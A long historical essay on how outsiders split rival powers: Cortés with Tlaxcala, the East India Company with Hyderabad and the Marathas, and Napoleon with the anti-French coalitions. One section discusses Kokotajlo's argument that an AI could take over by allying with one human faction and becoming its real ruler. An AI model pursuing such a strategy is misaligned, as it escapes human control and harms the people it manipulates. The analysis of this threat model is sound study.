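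Six Mexica envoys then arrived with cloth, feathers and salt, the goods Tlaxcala most lacked. In Torquemada's account, they appealed to a shared language and descent, and proposed ending the old wars so that the Tlaxcalans could enjoy what the empire had in abundance. In return, Tlaxcala would sacrifice the few remaining Christians. Another chronicler, Cervantes de Salazar, says the Mexica offered half of everything the two peoples might conquer together, as Martinez Baracs (1998) reports in *El gobierno indio de la Tlaxcala colonial 1521-1700*.

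The younger Xicotencatl wanted to accept. He argued that it was better to keep their old customs among their own people than to learn those of foreigners who wanted to control everything. He added that the Spaniards were now weak enough to get rid of easily.

Maxixcatzin appealed to the honour owed to guests, but he also argued that the Spaniards could bring Tlaxcala the same goods and help it expand, whereas everyone knew the Mexica were ambitious and treacherous. Once the Spaniards were gone, he said, the Mexica would be worse enemies than before, if only because Tlaxcala had sheltered Cortés. The argument grew so heated that Maxixcatzin pushed Xicotencatl down some steps. The envoys went home without an answer.

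The Mexica knew what Tlaxcala needed because their own blockade had caused the shortages. But they could restore the blockade at any time, and by then Tlaxcala would have given up its only new ally. The Spaniards still needed Tlaxcala's help to survive. Their weakness may even have made them more attractive partners, because a few hundred wounded men didn't look capable of ruling Mexico.

The Mexica had the same trouble with the Tarascans, whose kingdom lay to the west. *The tarascan rivals of Tenochtitlan* (Paredes Martínez, 2023) reports that Moctezuma proposed an alliance against the Spaniards in 1519, and that the Tarascans refused out of distrust and animosity. A sixteenth-century chronicle quoted in Hotel Mansión Iturbe's *La Relación de Michoacán* (2011) describes how a border official stopped ten of Moctezuma's envoys and asked the Tarascan ruler for instructions. The refusal suggests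 that the Mexica's reputation was a large part of the problem, because the Tarascans had no Spanish guests to protect and no alliance with Cortés to lose.

### What Tlaxcala asked for, and who recorded it

Hassig finds that Tlaxcala's kings demanded more than before to renew the alliance, including lordship over Cholula, Huejotzingo and Tepeaca. In a 1562 petition to the Spanish king, the Tlaxcalans recalled that Cortés had promised them, in the Crown's name, Tepeaca, Tecamachalco and other towns, as well as freedom from tribute. Cervantes de Salazar also reports a promise that Maxixcatzin would become the greatest lord in the new world.

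In his letter of October 1520, Cortés writes that the Tlaxcalan leaders promised to help him until death, out of loyalty to the king and anger at the Mexica. He mentions no debate and no demands in return. An essay published by Noticonquista (2020), a Mexican history project, describes the letter as little more than a legal fantasy by a fugitive from justice whose title nobody had recognised. Cortés had good reason to present the Tlaxcalans as willing vassals, because they made his expedition look lawful in a way that allies who bargained for their help would not.

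The accounts of the debate come from later writers. Hassig notes that López de Gómara, who wrote on Cortés's behalf, mentioned Xicotencatl's opposition about 25 years after the events, and that Díaz gave a fuller version after almost 60 years. Torquemada wrote later still. The speeches are therefore reconstructions, and Xicotencatl's reputation as a traitor may have influenced them.

The evidence for the promises comes mostly from the Tlaxcalans, who wanted the Crown to honour them. Gibson, in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, observes that the Tlaxcalans seem to have told the king nothing about the battles of 1519. Both they and Spanish writers had reasons to exaggerate Tlaxcala's loyalty, and the Tlaxcalans also had reasons to exaggerate what they had been owed for it. The alliance was certainly renewed, and some bargaining very likely took place, but the exact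 terms are uncertain. The detail about paying for food in gold is more believable than most, since it fits badly with the story of selfless friendship that Cortés was telling.

### How Cortés learned of local rivalries

Cortés couldn't speak Nahuatl, the language of both the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans. He relied on Malintzin, an enslaved woman he had acquired on the Gulf coast in 1519. She spoke Nahuatl and Maya, and at first a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya translated her Maya into Spanish. The University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes a Tlaxcalan painted cloth that shows Cortés meeting the elder Xicotencatl with her help.

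Cortés gave Malintzin little credit. The Center for History and New Media's *Letter, Hernán Cortés* notes that his letters to the king explicitly mention his Indigenous interpreter only twice, once simply as "the tongue". Memórica's *Conquista Tlaxcala* adds that his account of the Tlaxcalan alliance leaves her out and presents him as the main mediator. In the passage that calls her "the tongue", she passes on a Cholulan woman's warning of an attack. If Hassig is right that there was no hidden army, the warning was false or Cortés made too much of it. Through Malintzin, Cortés could learn what people said about their neighbours, but he had few ways to check it.

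Cortés also questioned his allies directly. Díaz describes him taking the Tlaxcalan lords aside to ask about the Mexica. Torquemada says the lords tried to hide their quarrel over the Mexica offer, but Cortés soon heard all about it and thanked Maxixcatzin. Learning of the quarrel helped Cortés afterwards, but it can't have won him the debate.

Some of the strategy came from the Tlaxcalans too. In Torquemada's account, Xicotencatl later made peace with Cortés and advised him to divide the Mexica from their allies before attacking Tenochtitlan, starting with Tepeaca. Cortés offered to pardon the people of Tepeaca if they abandoned the Mexica and befriended Tlaxcala, but they laughed at him. He then went to war with them, and Tlaxcala, hoping to gain territory, offered 50,000 soldiers, though that figure may well be inflated.

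Cortés gained more control over Tlaxcala as he needed it less. Maxixcatzin died of smallpox in December 1520. Cortés knighted his heir, a boy of about twelve, in a ceremony meant to show who now held the highest authority. By spring Cortés had powerful new allies from Texcoco, a city near Tenochtitlan, and the Tlaxcalans had finished the timber for his warships. He then hanged the younger Xicotencatl for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge, because other allies left during the war without punishment. He thinks Cortés and a Tlaxcalan rival wanted to get rid of Xicotencatl. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521.

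Hassig concludes that local rulers had been using Spanish troops in their own older struggles and realised too late that the Spaniards had different aims. For 1519 and 1520, this account is more convincing than the picture of Cortés as a master manipulator, but by 1521 Cortés could intervene in Tlaxcalan politics himself.

### What the Crown kept

Tlaxcala's leverage was greatest in July 1520, but it could get most of what it wanted only after victory. Cortés also made promises in the name of a king who had not authorised them. Over the following decades, the Tlaxcalans sent petitions and delegations to obtain what they could.

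| Promise or privilege | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rule over Tepeaca and other towns | Apparently never granted; Tlaxcalans were still citing it in 1562 |
| Freedom from tribute | Never took effect |
| The Crown would never give Tlaxcala away (1535) | Largely kept |
| No grants of Tlaxcalan land to outsiders (1535) | Useful in some disputes, but such grants multiplied |
| No compulsory labour outside the province | Not kept |

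The 1535 decree, which mattered most, kept Tlaxcala out of the *encomienda* system, in which the Crown assigned Indigenous communities' labour or tribute to individual Spaniards. Martinez Baracs shows that it also helped the province keep its own Indigenous government and much of its territory. But when the Crown confirmed the decree in 1563, it left out the clause about land. In 1793 Tlaxcala won separation from the neighbouring administration of Puebla.

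The Crown avoided the promise on tribute partly by calling the payment a "recognition". Tlaxcala owed a fixed 8,000 *fanegas* of maize a year, roughly 12,000 bushels, which became harder to pay as disease reduced the population. Gibson finds that Tlaxcalans paid tribute every year from 1521 and worked on projects outside the province, including Puebla's cathedral. He judges that many of their privileges were purely honorary.

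Maxixcatzin's advice therefore looks good for the war but much worse for the century that followed. Xicotencatl's warning that the foreigners wanted to command in everything turned out to be right. Still, nobody knows whether the Mexica would have kept their word to Tlaxcala after destroying the Spaniards.

### A precedent for AI takeover?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses this conquest to dispute the assumption that an AI would need more strength than everyone else combined to take over the world. He argues that small groups have conquered large regions with only a modest advantage in technology and diplomacy. Besides Cortés, he cites Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

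Kokotajlo argues that technology cannot be the whole explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He also doesn't think that Spain and Portugal happened to produce three geniuses at once. He suggests that the conquerors had more experience of dealing with unfamiliar societies, so they were better at judging whom to ally with and when they could break their word. An AI might have a similar advantage through greater intelligence. It could advise one human faction against others and gradually become that faction's real ruler, without having to fight humanity as a whole.

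In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next fight. The conquest of Mexico fits this description well. By his figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan.

Critics replied that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox had shattered the American empires, so their defeat is weak evidence of what a small advantage can achieve. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even an empire with 90% fewer people would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett objected that a society that loses so many people also loses its chain of command, and with it far more than 90% of its power.

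The dates in Tlaxcala support Kokotajlo's view of the alliances. Tlaxcala first joined Cortés in 1519, before smallpox arrived. Hassig dates the epidemic in Tenochtitlan to the autumn of 1520, after the Spaniards had taken refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor, but also Maxixcatzin, Cortés's best friend on the Tlaxcalan council. It may have made the siege of Tenochtitlan much easier, but it can't explain why Cortés still had allies.

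The criticism did lead Kokotajlo to limit his claim to periods of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading several histories of the conquests. He had also argued that ordinary wars and unrest would produce enough willing allies, so an AI wouldn't have to wait for a plague. Tlaxcala also supports this argument, because the Mexica empire was not in chaos in 1519 but still had an independent enemy with a large army.

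Tlaxcala's existing conflict with the Mexica weakens Kokotajlo's emphasis on diplomatic skill. He describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking about rebelling, but the Mexica had never ruled it. As with the Sino-Soviet split, the quarrel began long before the outsider who benefited from it got involved. Commenters on his talk similarly noted that hostile local peoples were looking for allies against their strongest neighbours. Kokotajlo had asked why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' own divisions, and answered that diplomatic skill was only part of the reason. Hassig's account suggests that local rulers did exploit the Spaniards, using them as soldiers in local wars, but didn't foresee what would follow.

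It is also unclear how often such ventures succeed. Asked at the talk about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and he added that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. Three successes can show that a small force sometimes wins, but not that it usually does. The technological advantage may also have been larger than he allows. Another participant said that Mexica weapons could hardly pierce Spanish armour. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for local cloth armour, and that plenty of Spaniards died in battle.

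His thought experiment is also less persuasive if the 500 warriors come from Tlaxcala, because they would already have had an army behind them. They might still have failed, but for a different reason. Other cities could easily have feared a Tlaxcalan empire as much as a Mexica one. A small band of foreigners, by contrast, looked like a useful addition to somebody else's coalition. An AI with few resources might have the same advantage.

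## The East India Company and the Indian states, 1784 to 1805

By the 1780s the English East India Company, a trading corporation run from London, was plainly a major power in India. It governed Bengal, one of India's richest regions, and had recently kept 70,000 soldiers in the field. Its neighbours had good reason to combine against it, but when it went to war with Mysore in 1790, Hyderabad and the Marathas fought on its side. They helped to cripple the state best able to join them in resisting the Company, and by 1803 their own rulers relied on Company troops for protection.

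### Old enemies and broken alliances

Mysore was the strongest of the three Indian powers. Haidar Ali ruled it until 1782, and his son Tipu Sultan after him. Hyderabad, whose ruler was called the Nizam, was the weakest. The Marathas were a confederacy of chiefs in western and central India. Their nominal leader, the Peshwa, held court at Poona, but he was still a boy, so a minister, Nana Fadnavis, governed for him.

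These states had little reason to trust one another. In 1767 the Nizam marched with the Company against Mysore, changed sides during the campaign, and changed back the next year. The Marathas repeatedly invaded Mysore. But *Haidar Ali And Tipu Sultan* records that the Marathas and the Nizam once joined Haidar of Mysore against the English. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor-general, broke up this 1780 coalition. He returned the coastal district of Guntur to the Nizam's brother, which helped keep the Nizam out of the fighting, and made peace with the Marathas in 1782, leaving Mysore to fight alone until 1784.

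The three Indian powers were soon at war with each other. According to *The History of India*, a nineteenth-century British work plainly hostile to Tipu, he demanded land from the Nizam and took a fort from the Marathas. In 1786 Nana and the Nizam agreed to conquer Mysore and divide it between them. Tipu won most of the fighting, but after nine months he offered to pay 4.5 million rupees (45 lakhs) and return many of the places he had captured, apparently because he feared that the Company was about to join his enemies.

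### The bargaining before the war

The Nizam asked for protection almost as soon as Lord Cornwallis, the new governor-general, landed in 1786. Cornwallis refused because of Pitt's India Act of 1784, which condemned schemes of conquest in India. The Act barred a governor-general from starting a war or promising to defend an Indian state without permission from London, except to protect British territory or existing allies from imminent attack.

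In 1788 Cornwallis moved troops to the border and demanded Guntur, which an old treaty had assigned to the Company. The Nizam gave it up at once. He then asked the Company to honour its side of the treaty by lending him two battalions and handing over a province that Mysore now held. Meanwhile he sent an envoy to Tipu to propose an alliance against the English. Tipu agreed, provided that he could marry one of the Nizam's daughters. The Nizam thought Tipu's family far beneath his own and refused. A marriage might have made the alliance harder to break, and it was one of the few guarantees the two rulers could have given each other.

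Cornwallis answered the Nizam in July 1789 with a letter that he said had the full force of a treaty. It promised the Nizam the province if the Company ever took it with his help. It also let him use the Company's battalions against anyone except the Company's allies, and Tipu was not on the list of allies. Some later writers blamed this letter for the war, and it certainly stretched the limits of the Act, but Tipu attacked first. In December 1789 he assaulted the defences of Travancore, a small state under Company protection, which gave Cornwallis a defensive reason to fight.

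In the treaties of 1790, the three allies agreed to divide their conquests equally. The Nizam and the Marathas would each supply 10,000 horsemen on request, at the Company's expense, and British troops would accompany their armies. If Tipu attacked any of the allies after the war, the others would join to punish him.

The Nizam also wanted a promise of protection against the Marathas, who claimed large arrears of tribute from him. He expected them to press the claim once Mysore could no longer balance their power, so he delayed ratification while he tried to get the promise. Cornwallis couldn't give it without offending the Marathas, and the Nizam had to settle for a vague assurance of friendship.

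The Marathas kept looking for a better offer. Nana signed the treaty on 1 June 1790, but Tipu's envoys stayed at Poona until August because the ministers hoped he would buy their neutrality with land. The next year, when Cornwallis was retreating from Mysore with a starving army, the Maratha commanders asked him for a loan of 14 lakhs. Cornwallis feared they would otherwise go over to Tipu, so he took the silver from ships that were about to sail for China.

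Tipu made peace in 1792. He gave up half his territory, agreed to pay 30 million rupees and handed over two of his sons as hostages. By the British account, the allies had done little to earn their share. The Nizam's cavalry mostly consumed the army's supplies, and one Maratha army reached the British camp two weeks after the war had ended. Cornwallis still gave each ally exactly a third of the land and money. The Company's own third of the land was worth 4 million rupees a year.

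### How a restriction could attract allies

Most historians have attributed the Company's success to its military strength. Oak and Swamy (2009), in *Commitment and Conquest*, argue that this strength also carried a risk, since it could have driven the Indian states to form coalitions against the Company. Yet the states so often helped it instead. The traditional explanation is that they failed to see the long-term threat.

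Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior*, studied the negotiations before the war of 1790 and found that the Company's allies were not myopic. The Act of 1784 had limited the Company's scope for unprovoked attacks, and the Company had changed its behaviour in response. This made its promises more credible, so it could win over rulers who were knowingly pursuing their own interests. The Indian states, which had no parliament to restrain them, could make only less credible promises to one another.

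A stronger partner makes victory more likely but can also do more damage afterwards, so the Company could become a more attractive ally by accepting limits on what it might do with its strength. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruler expects to gain 40 lakhs a year by helping a partner defeat Mysore, but would lose 100 lakhs a year if the partner then attacked him. If he thinks the chance of an attack is one in two, his expected loss is 50 lakhs and he should refuse, but if he thinks it is one in five, the expected loss falls to 20 lakhs and he should accept. An AI might also become a more attractive ally if it were bound in a way that others could check.

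The Nizam's behaviour fits this argument well. In 1790 he wanted the Company to protect him from the Marathas, his own allies. He had also seen the Act restrain the Company in 1786, when it kept Cornwallis from making an alliance with him. When the Marathas later threatened him, he told the Company that he had joined the treaty of 1790 because he trusted British good faith, not the Marathas. He was asking for help and had reason to flatter the British, but the remark matches what he had sought five years earlier.

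The argument fits the Marathas less well. Nana responded coldly to Cornwallis's first approaches and joined after Tipu attacked Travancore. The Marathas hated Tipu, wanted back the land he had taken and could use British artillery to retake it. They might have joined even if they had thought the Company only slightly more honest than their other neighbours.

### Strength, money and short-sightedness

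Military strength helped the Company to win. The historian Bruce Collins attributes its success in 1790–92 to wide-ranging organisation, including maintaining and deploying its armies effectively. But an article from the South African Military History Society casts doubt on whether the Company's officers organised their army for efficiency, and calls its victory over Mysore in 1799 deceptively easy. The first campaign against Tipu failed in 1790, and in May 1791 Cornwallis had to destroy his siege guns and retreat. The allies then asked for a loan rather than leaving, which suggests that they had not joined only because the Company looked unbeatable, although they knew when they asked that Tipu would also pay.

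In *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010), the economic historian Tirthankar Roy puts more weight on money. He rejects the idea that Europeans won through superior military knowledge, because Indian rulers hired many European officers and most of the Company's own soldiers were Indian. He also doesn't accept that Europeans had a special talent for treacherous deals, since ancient Indian manuals on statecraft recommended intrigue as a weapon.

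Roy attributes the difference to how each state paid for war. The Company controlled Bengal and drew revenue from neighbouring Awadh, and land on the Ganges floodplain may have yielded up to four times as much as land in the dry interior. The Company also gave landlords saleable property rights in return for complying with its new system. Many Indian rulers had to reward their commanders with tax concessions and land rights, so long wars drained their power. Only the Company managed to increase its revenue while it kept fighting. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* adds that Indian bankers supported the Company because it offered their capital more security than its rivals did. It reports that by the end of the century Bengal gave the Company a yearly surplus of 25 million rupees, while the Maratha chief Mahadji Sindhia struggled to get 1.2 million from his lands in Malwa.

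The Company used this wealth in its war with Mysore. Cornwallis retreated for lack of food, but within six months he set out again with a hundred elephants carrying treasure and 60,000 bullocks carrying provisions. The bullocks belonged to professional carriers, and more than a quarter of the animals had served Tipu's army the year before.

Money also made part of the Company's promise believable, since an ally could expect it to pay its bills. But a rich partner may still attack its ally after the war, and wealth makes such an attack more dangerous. Roy's argument is therefore a better explanation of how the Company could outlast its rivals than of why they helped it.

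Myopia is the least supported explanation. The Nizam predicted the Maratha attack that came in 1795. In 1793 Mahadji Sindhia said openly at Poona that the Company had grown too powerful and that the Marathas ought to support Tipu as a counterweight. When the British captured Tipu's capital in 1799, they found papers showing that both of the Company's allies had written to him secretly during the peace talks of 1792. These rulers understood the balance of power, though they may have misjudged how quickly the Company would overturn it.

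The secret letters also show that the allies did not fully trust the Company. A later version of *Commitment and Conquest* (2010) accepts that military strength and the Indian states' distrust of one another were part of the explanation, but argues that the Company's credibility, though imperfect, was essential.

That claim is hard to test by comparing 1780, when the Indian states united against the Company, with 1790, when they didn't, because the Act was not the only change between those years. Tipu also quarrelled with both of his neighbours, and the Company's finances recovered. In 1785 the Company had a debt of 60 million rupees and owed its army and officials back pay, but in 1790 Bengal's income exceeded its spending by 20 million a year. The case for credibility is therefore strongest for Hyderabad, which had to choose between partners that could each destroy it.

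### The restraint that left Hyderabad undefended

The Act made it easier to believe that the Company wouldn't attack an ally, but harder to believe that it would defend one. After the war, Cornwallis proposed a treaty to settle when the three allies had to help one another against Tipu. The Nizam welcomed it, hoping that closer ties with the Company would restrain the Marathas. The Marathas refused to sign for the same reason. After a year of talks, Cornwallis gave up and accepted their verbal assurance that they would honour the existing treaty.

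His successor, Sir John Shore, took the Act seriously. When the Marathas prepared to attack Hyderabad and Tipu announced that he would join them, the Nizam asked the Company for the help against Tipu that the treaty of 1790 had promised. *Administration of Sir John Shore, 1793–1798*, a chapter of *The History of India*, explains that Shore decided the treaty no longer bound the Company once one of the three allies had joined the common enemy. He also feared an expensive war and doubted that his commander-in-chief could manage it.

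In March 1795 the Marathas defeated the Nizam at Kharda. They took land worth 3.5 million rupees a year, demanded another 30 million rupees and carried off his chief minister. Shore had not allowed the two Company battalions in the Nizam's pay to fight. The furious Nizam dismissed them and relied instead on a corps under French officers, which had already grown to 18,000 men. He called the British back only when one of his sons rebelled that summer.

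Restraint may not always make a divider more persuasive, because a weak coalition member usually wants the divider to protect it from others as well as leave it alone. The Act helped the Company assure such a member that it would be left alone, but made it harder to offer protection.

### Protection that became dependence

Richard Wellesley became governor-general in 1798 and had little patience with the Act, which Parliament had not repealed but had done little to enforce. Critics in the House of Commons had called Cornwallis's treaties infamous, but the House approved both the treaties and the land he had gained. Britain was at war with France, and Tipu had sent agents to a French island to seek help, so Wellesley could present an expansion of British power as defence. A letter to London and its reply could take most of a year.

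Wellesley's first success was with Hyderabad. Under a treaty of September 1798, the Nizam agreed to dismiss his French officers, take in about 6,000 Company soldiers and pay roughly 24 lakhs a year for them. The next year the Nizam helped the Company destroy Mysore. Tipu died defending his capital, and the Nizam again received a share of the land.

This arrangement is called a subsidiary alliance, after the subsidy that the protected ruler paid. Awadh had had one for years when Cornwallis cut its payment in 1786 from 74 lakhs a year to 50. The reduced payment was less than a quarter of Awadh's revenue and covered its defence against invasion. The bargain could look reasonable to a frightened ruler, since Company troops fought well and he did not have to pay to train them.

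Over time, however, the ruler lost the means to leave the alliance. He had less money and less need for his own army, so he let it decline. The soldiers near his capital took orders from the Company. If he fell behind with the subsidy, or if the Company wanted better security for it, he had to hand over land instead of cash. That left him with less revenue to rebuild his army. The treaties also restricted his dealings with other states, which made it hard to find another protector.

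In 1800 the Nizam of Hyderabad gave the Company all the land he had gained from Mysore in 1792 and 1799, to pay for a larger garrison. In return, the Company promised to defend him against every enemy, including the Marathas. He now had the guarantee he had asked for in 1790, but he had given up everything he had received for helping the Company. In 1801 Awadh gave up about half its territory under a similar settlement. The *Introduction* to *Empire of Influence* (Wilkinson, 2023) describes the Company's allies as independent in name but subordinate in practice.

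Oak and Swamy's argument explains the treaty of 1790 much better than the treaty of 1798. By 1798 the Nizam had just learned how much British neutrality could hurt him, and he was too weak to face the Marathas alone. Once Company soldiers surrounded his capital, it hardly mattered whether he still believed the Company's promises.

### What the Residents reported

The Company learned about these courts mainly through its Residents, the political agents who lived there as diplomats and reported on the ruler's money, army and quarrels. A catalogue entry at The National Archives lists material that officials collected, including particulars of Tipu's revenues and army in 1788, a translation of his regulations for governing Mysore, and notes by Charles Malet, the Resident at Poona, on relations between Poona and Sindhia. The Residents also received orders. The British Library's *Letters from Lord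 Cornwallis to Sir Charles Warre Malet, Resident at Poona* contain instructions on how to deal with the Marathas during the war, especially over Tipu.

The Residents depended heavily on Indian expertise. Each had a *munshi*, an Indian secretary, and *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web* (2019) argues that such intermediaries' knowledge mattered even more at these courts than in the lands the Company ruled directly. The Company also took over the Mughal system of newswriters, whom the emperors had appointed to collect and send them particular kinds of information. Fisher's *The Office of Akhbār Nawīs* (2008) shows that the Residents gradually subordinated that office and redefined it.

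Residents found it easier to collect reports than to know what to do with them. Wilkinson (2023), in *Negotiating the Disinformation Order*, finds that they developed elaborate ways to detect forged letters and tended to distrust rumours, which might be gossip or planted by an enemy. But they couldn't ignore rumours altogether, especially when stories of Company brutality were spreading in the streets. Some Residents also misrepresented their activities to their superiors, and officials in Calcutta, the Company's capital, often failed to answer Residents. Her doctoral thesis, *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts*, adds that the Indian officials they relied on had their own interests.

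The Company's information about armies could be even worse. In May 1791 Cornwallis thought the Maratha forces were 150 miles away when they were about to ride into his camp with food. A week's warning of their arrival might have saved the campaign. He had allotted only 2,000 rupees a month to field intelligence, and Tipu's spies were intercepting the allies' messages.

The Residents probably shaped the details of the Company's offers more than their main terms. The Nizam said openly that he feared the Marathas, so the Company didn't need a spy to find out. Cornwallis knew in 1790 what the Nizam most wanted but couldn't offer it. The Company didn't know that both its allies were writing to Tipu in 1792, yet the peace held. Residents became more important once the subsidiary alliances were in place, because the Company needed someone at court to notice when a ruler broke the terms.

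### The Marathas divide themselves

The Marathas were now the only power in India that could seriously threaten the Company, and their leaders trusted one another even less than the allies of 1790 had. Baji Rao became Peshwa in 1796 after promising 20 million rupees to Daulat Rao Sindhia, Mahadji's young successor. He couldn't pay, so he suggested that Sindhia's men take the money from Poona's wealthy residents, and they tortured bankers and merchants to get it. Baji Rao also used Sindhia to remove Nana Fadnavis, whom Sindhia's men seized during a ceremonial visit, and then agreed to a plan to murder Sindhia.

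In October 1802 another chief, Jaswant Rao Holkar, defeated the combined armies of Sindhia and the Peshwa outside Poona. The Peshwa, Baji Rao, was the nominal head of the confederacy, but he now had nothing left to bargain with. He fled to Bassein on the coast and signed a treaty with the Company on 31 December. The Company would restore him to power and station at least 6,000 soldiers in his territory. He would give up land worth 26 lakhs a year to pay for them, let the Company settle his claims on Hyderabad, and consult it before dealing with other states.

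The other chiefs could see what the treaty meant for them, but only Sindhia and the Raja of Berar went to war with the Company in August 1803. Holkar, who had beaten Sindhia less than a year before, stayed out. The Gaekwad of Baroda already had Company troops on his land and gave Sindhia no help. By the end of December the Company had defeated both opponents and made a separate peace treaty with each, taking large territories from both.

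Holkar began his own war in 1804, after the others had stopped fighting. He forced one British column into a disastrous retreat, and the British then failed to take his ally's fortress at Bharatpur. If one chief could do this without the others, the whole confederacy might have won much better terms in 1803. Oak and Swamy's reasoning suggests that the Company's neighbours should have become more willing to unite once Wellesley abandoned restraint. Two of the Maratha chiefs did unite, but the confederacy's older quarrels kept the rest apart, and by then the Nizam and the Peshwa both had Company garrisons.

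The Company's directors disliked the cost of Wellesley's wars, and in 1805 Cornwallis came back to replace him and make peace. Cornwallis died within a few months, but his successor returned most of Holkar's lands that December. The Company's garrisons stayed in the territories of the Nizam and the Peshwa.

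## France and the coalitions against it, 1795 to 1814

Seven coalitions fought France between 1793 and 1815. Austria, Prussia and Russia supplied most of the soldiers, while Britain supplied money and a navy. The early coalitions broke up as France beat their members and made peace with them separately. Revolutionary France used this method before Napoleon Bonaparte took power in 1799, and he kept it. *The Third Coalition*, a chapter of an older diplomatic history, says Napoleon's rule was to deal with his adversaries one at a time. The method worked for almost twenty years, then failed in 1813 and 1814 against much the same opponents.

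### Basel and Campo Formio

In 1794 Prussia was fighting France in the west while Poland, which it hoped to divide with Russia and Austria, was in revolt to the east. A University of North Carolina timeline shows how quickly Prussia's position changed. In October it renounced its alliance with Britain and the Dutch. In January 1795 Russia and Austria agreed on how to divide Poland, and French troops occupied Amsterdam. Prussia made peace with France at Basel on 5 April.

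The peace freed Prussia's army for Poland and made northern Germany neutral under Prussian protection. France kept control of the land west of the Rhine, including some Prussian territory, and secretly promised to compensate Prussia elsewhere if that land became permanently French. Spain made its own peace in July and Hesse-Kassel in August. Austria now had to do most of the fighting in Germany, with about 175,000 soldiers against 187,000 French. It won that year's campaign, so Prussia's departure did not ruin the coalition at once. But in 1796 Bonaparte forced Austria's Italian ally, Sardinia, to make peace, and by the next spring he was marching towards Vienna.

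Under the Treaty of Campo Formio, signed in October 1797, Austria gave up Belgium and Milan. In exchange, it received the city of Venice and much of the Venetian Republic's territory, which bordered its own lands and gave it a longer coast. France was thus compensating Austria with land from a third country, which had been neutral until French troops occupied it that May. The peace left Britain without a major ally on the continent. German princes lost their lands west of the Rhine, and a congress met at Rastatt to find them replacement territory.

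Both deals were selective accommodation, but Prussia's lasted much longer. Prussia stayed out of the next two coalitions, while Austria was fighting France again in 1799. Prussia would lose its reward, a neutral zone, if it went back to war, whereas Austria already had Venice and could keep it while fighting, at least until France won. Napoleon took Venetia back after defeating Austria in 1805 and added it to his kingdom of Italy.

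### Hanover, promised twice

Hanover was a German state that belonged to George III of Britain. French troops had occupied it in 1803, so Napoleon held territory that both Britain and Prussia wanted.

In November 1805 Prussia nearly joined the Third Coalition. French soldiers had marched through its territory of Ansbach without permission, and Prussia promised Russia that it would enter the war if Napoleon rejected its mediation. Before the Prussian envoy, Count Haugwitz, could deliver these terms, Napoleon defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. On 15 December Haugwitz instead signed a treaty with France under which Prussia would get Hanover and give up Ansbach, Cleves and Neuchâtel.

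The Prussian government tried to improve the terms before ratifying them, and was so confident Napoleon would agree that it put most of its army on a peace footing in January. Meanwhile Charles James Fox, who wanted peace with France, became Britain's foreign secretary. On 4 February 1806 Napoleon told his foreign minister, Talleyrand, that if Fox was really in office, France could cede Hanover to Prussia only as part of a settlement that secured peace. Fox made no immediate offer, so on 15 February Napoleon gave Prussia a harsher treaty, which required it to annex Hanover at once and close three rivers to British trade. Prussia could hardly refuse, since the French army was ready for war and the Prussian army was not.

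Britain responded by blockading Prussia's ports and seizing several hundred of its ships. *'An odd question enough'* (Simms 2009) finds that the occupation of Hanover caused this conflict, not the closing of the ports, which historians had usually blamed. The side payment had therefore made Prussia an enemy of Britain, which paid for the coalitions. Prussia was also dealing with both sides. King Frederick William III had just promised to support France in some future wars when he secretly agreed with Tsar Alexander of Russia not to join any attack on Russia.

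Fox and Talleyrand began to discuss peace that spring. Britain insisted on negotiating together with its allies, as Hansard's *Declaration of the King of Great Britain* records, but Napoleon refused joint talks. In June Talleyrand sent Fox a message through Lord Yarmouth, an Englishman whom France had just released from detention. Talleyrand said that Hanover "should make no difficulty" and that Russia was willing to negotiate separately.

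Napoleon had the Russian envoy, Oubril, delayed on the road to Paris in the hope of settling with Britain first. When that failed, Talleyrand pressed Oubril, who signed a separate treaty on 20 July. Napoleon hoped this would force Britain to settle too. He was approaching the coalition members in turn, as the more successful sellers did in the Copenhagen experiment. But a buyer's acceptance in the experiment was final, whereas Oubril's treaty needed the approval of Tsar Alexander, who refused.

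By the end of July the French had drafted a treaty with Britain that would return Hanover to George III. It offered Prussia other German lands with as many people as the territories Prussia had given up to France. Yarmouth told the Prussian ambassador in Paris about the offer of Hanover, and the news reached Berlin on 6 August. At the time, Napoleon was claiming credit with the Prussian government for refusing to rob Prussia to make peace with Britain. On 9 August Frederick William mobilised part of his army, though he did not yet intend to declare war.

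Hanover was only one of Prussia's grievances. Napoleon's brother-in-law Murat had pushed Prussian troops out of three small districts. Napoleon had organised most of western Germany into a confederation under his protection, then invited Prussia to form its own in the north while quietly discouraging states from joining. He was also rumoured to be planning to give Prussia's Polish provinces to Russia. In late August a French military court had a Nuremberg bookseller shot for circulating a patriotic pamphlet, which caused fury in Berlin. According to *The Third Coalition*, that summer's events convinced the king that Napoleon meant either to force a war on him or to leave him unable to resist. Alexander's rejection of Oubril's treaty then strengthened the war party, because Prussia might now have Russian help.

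The discovery probably did most harm by making later French assurances useless. Napoleon's former secretary Bourrienne writes in his memoirs that it doomed a last French attempt to reopen talks with Prussia. Bourrienne is not always reliable, but this claim is plausible, because if Napoleon would trade away Hanover within months of giving it to Prussia, he might do the same with whatever he offered next. Even fair compensation would not have removed this problem, because he had acted without asking Prussia.

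Napoleon gave Hanover to Prussia and then offered it to Britain, although both had representatives in Paris who could talk to each other. He could instead have told both governments that it would go to whichever settled first. He also failed to win Britain over. Fox, who had wanted peace, came to despair of it because of "the shuffling, insincere way in which they [the French] act".

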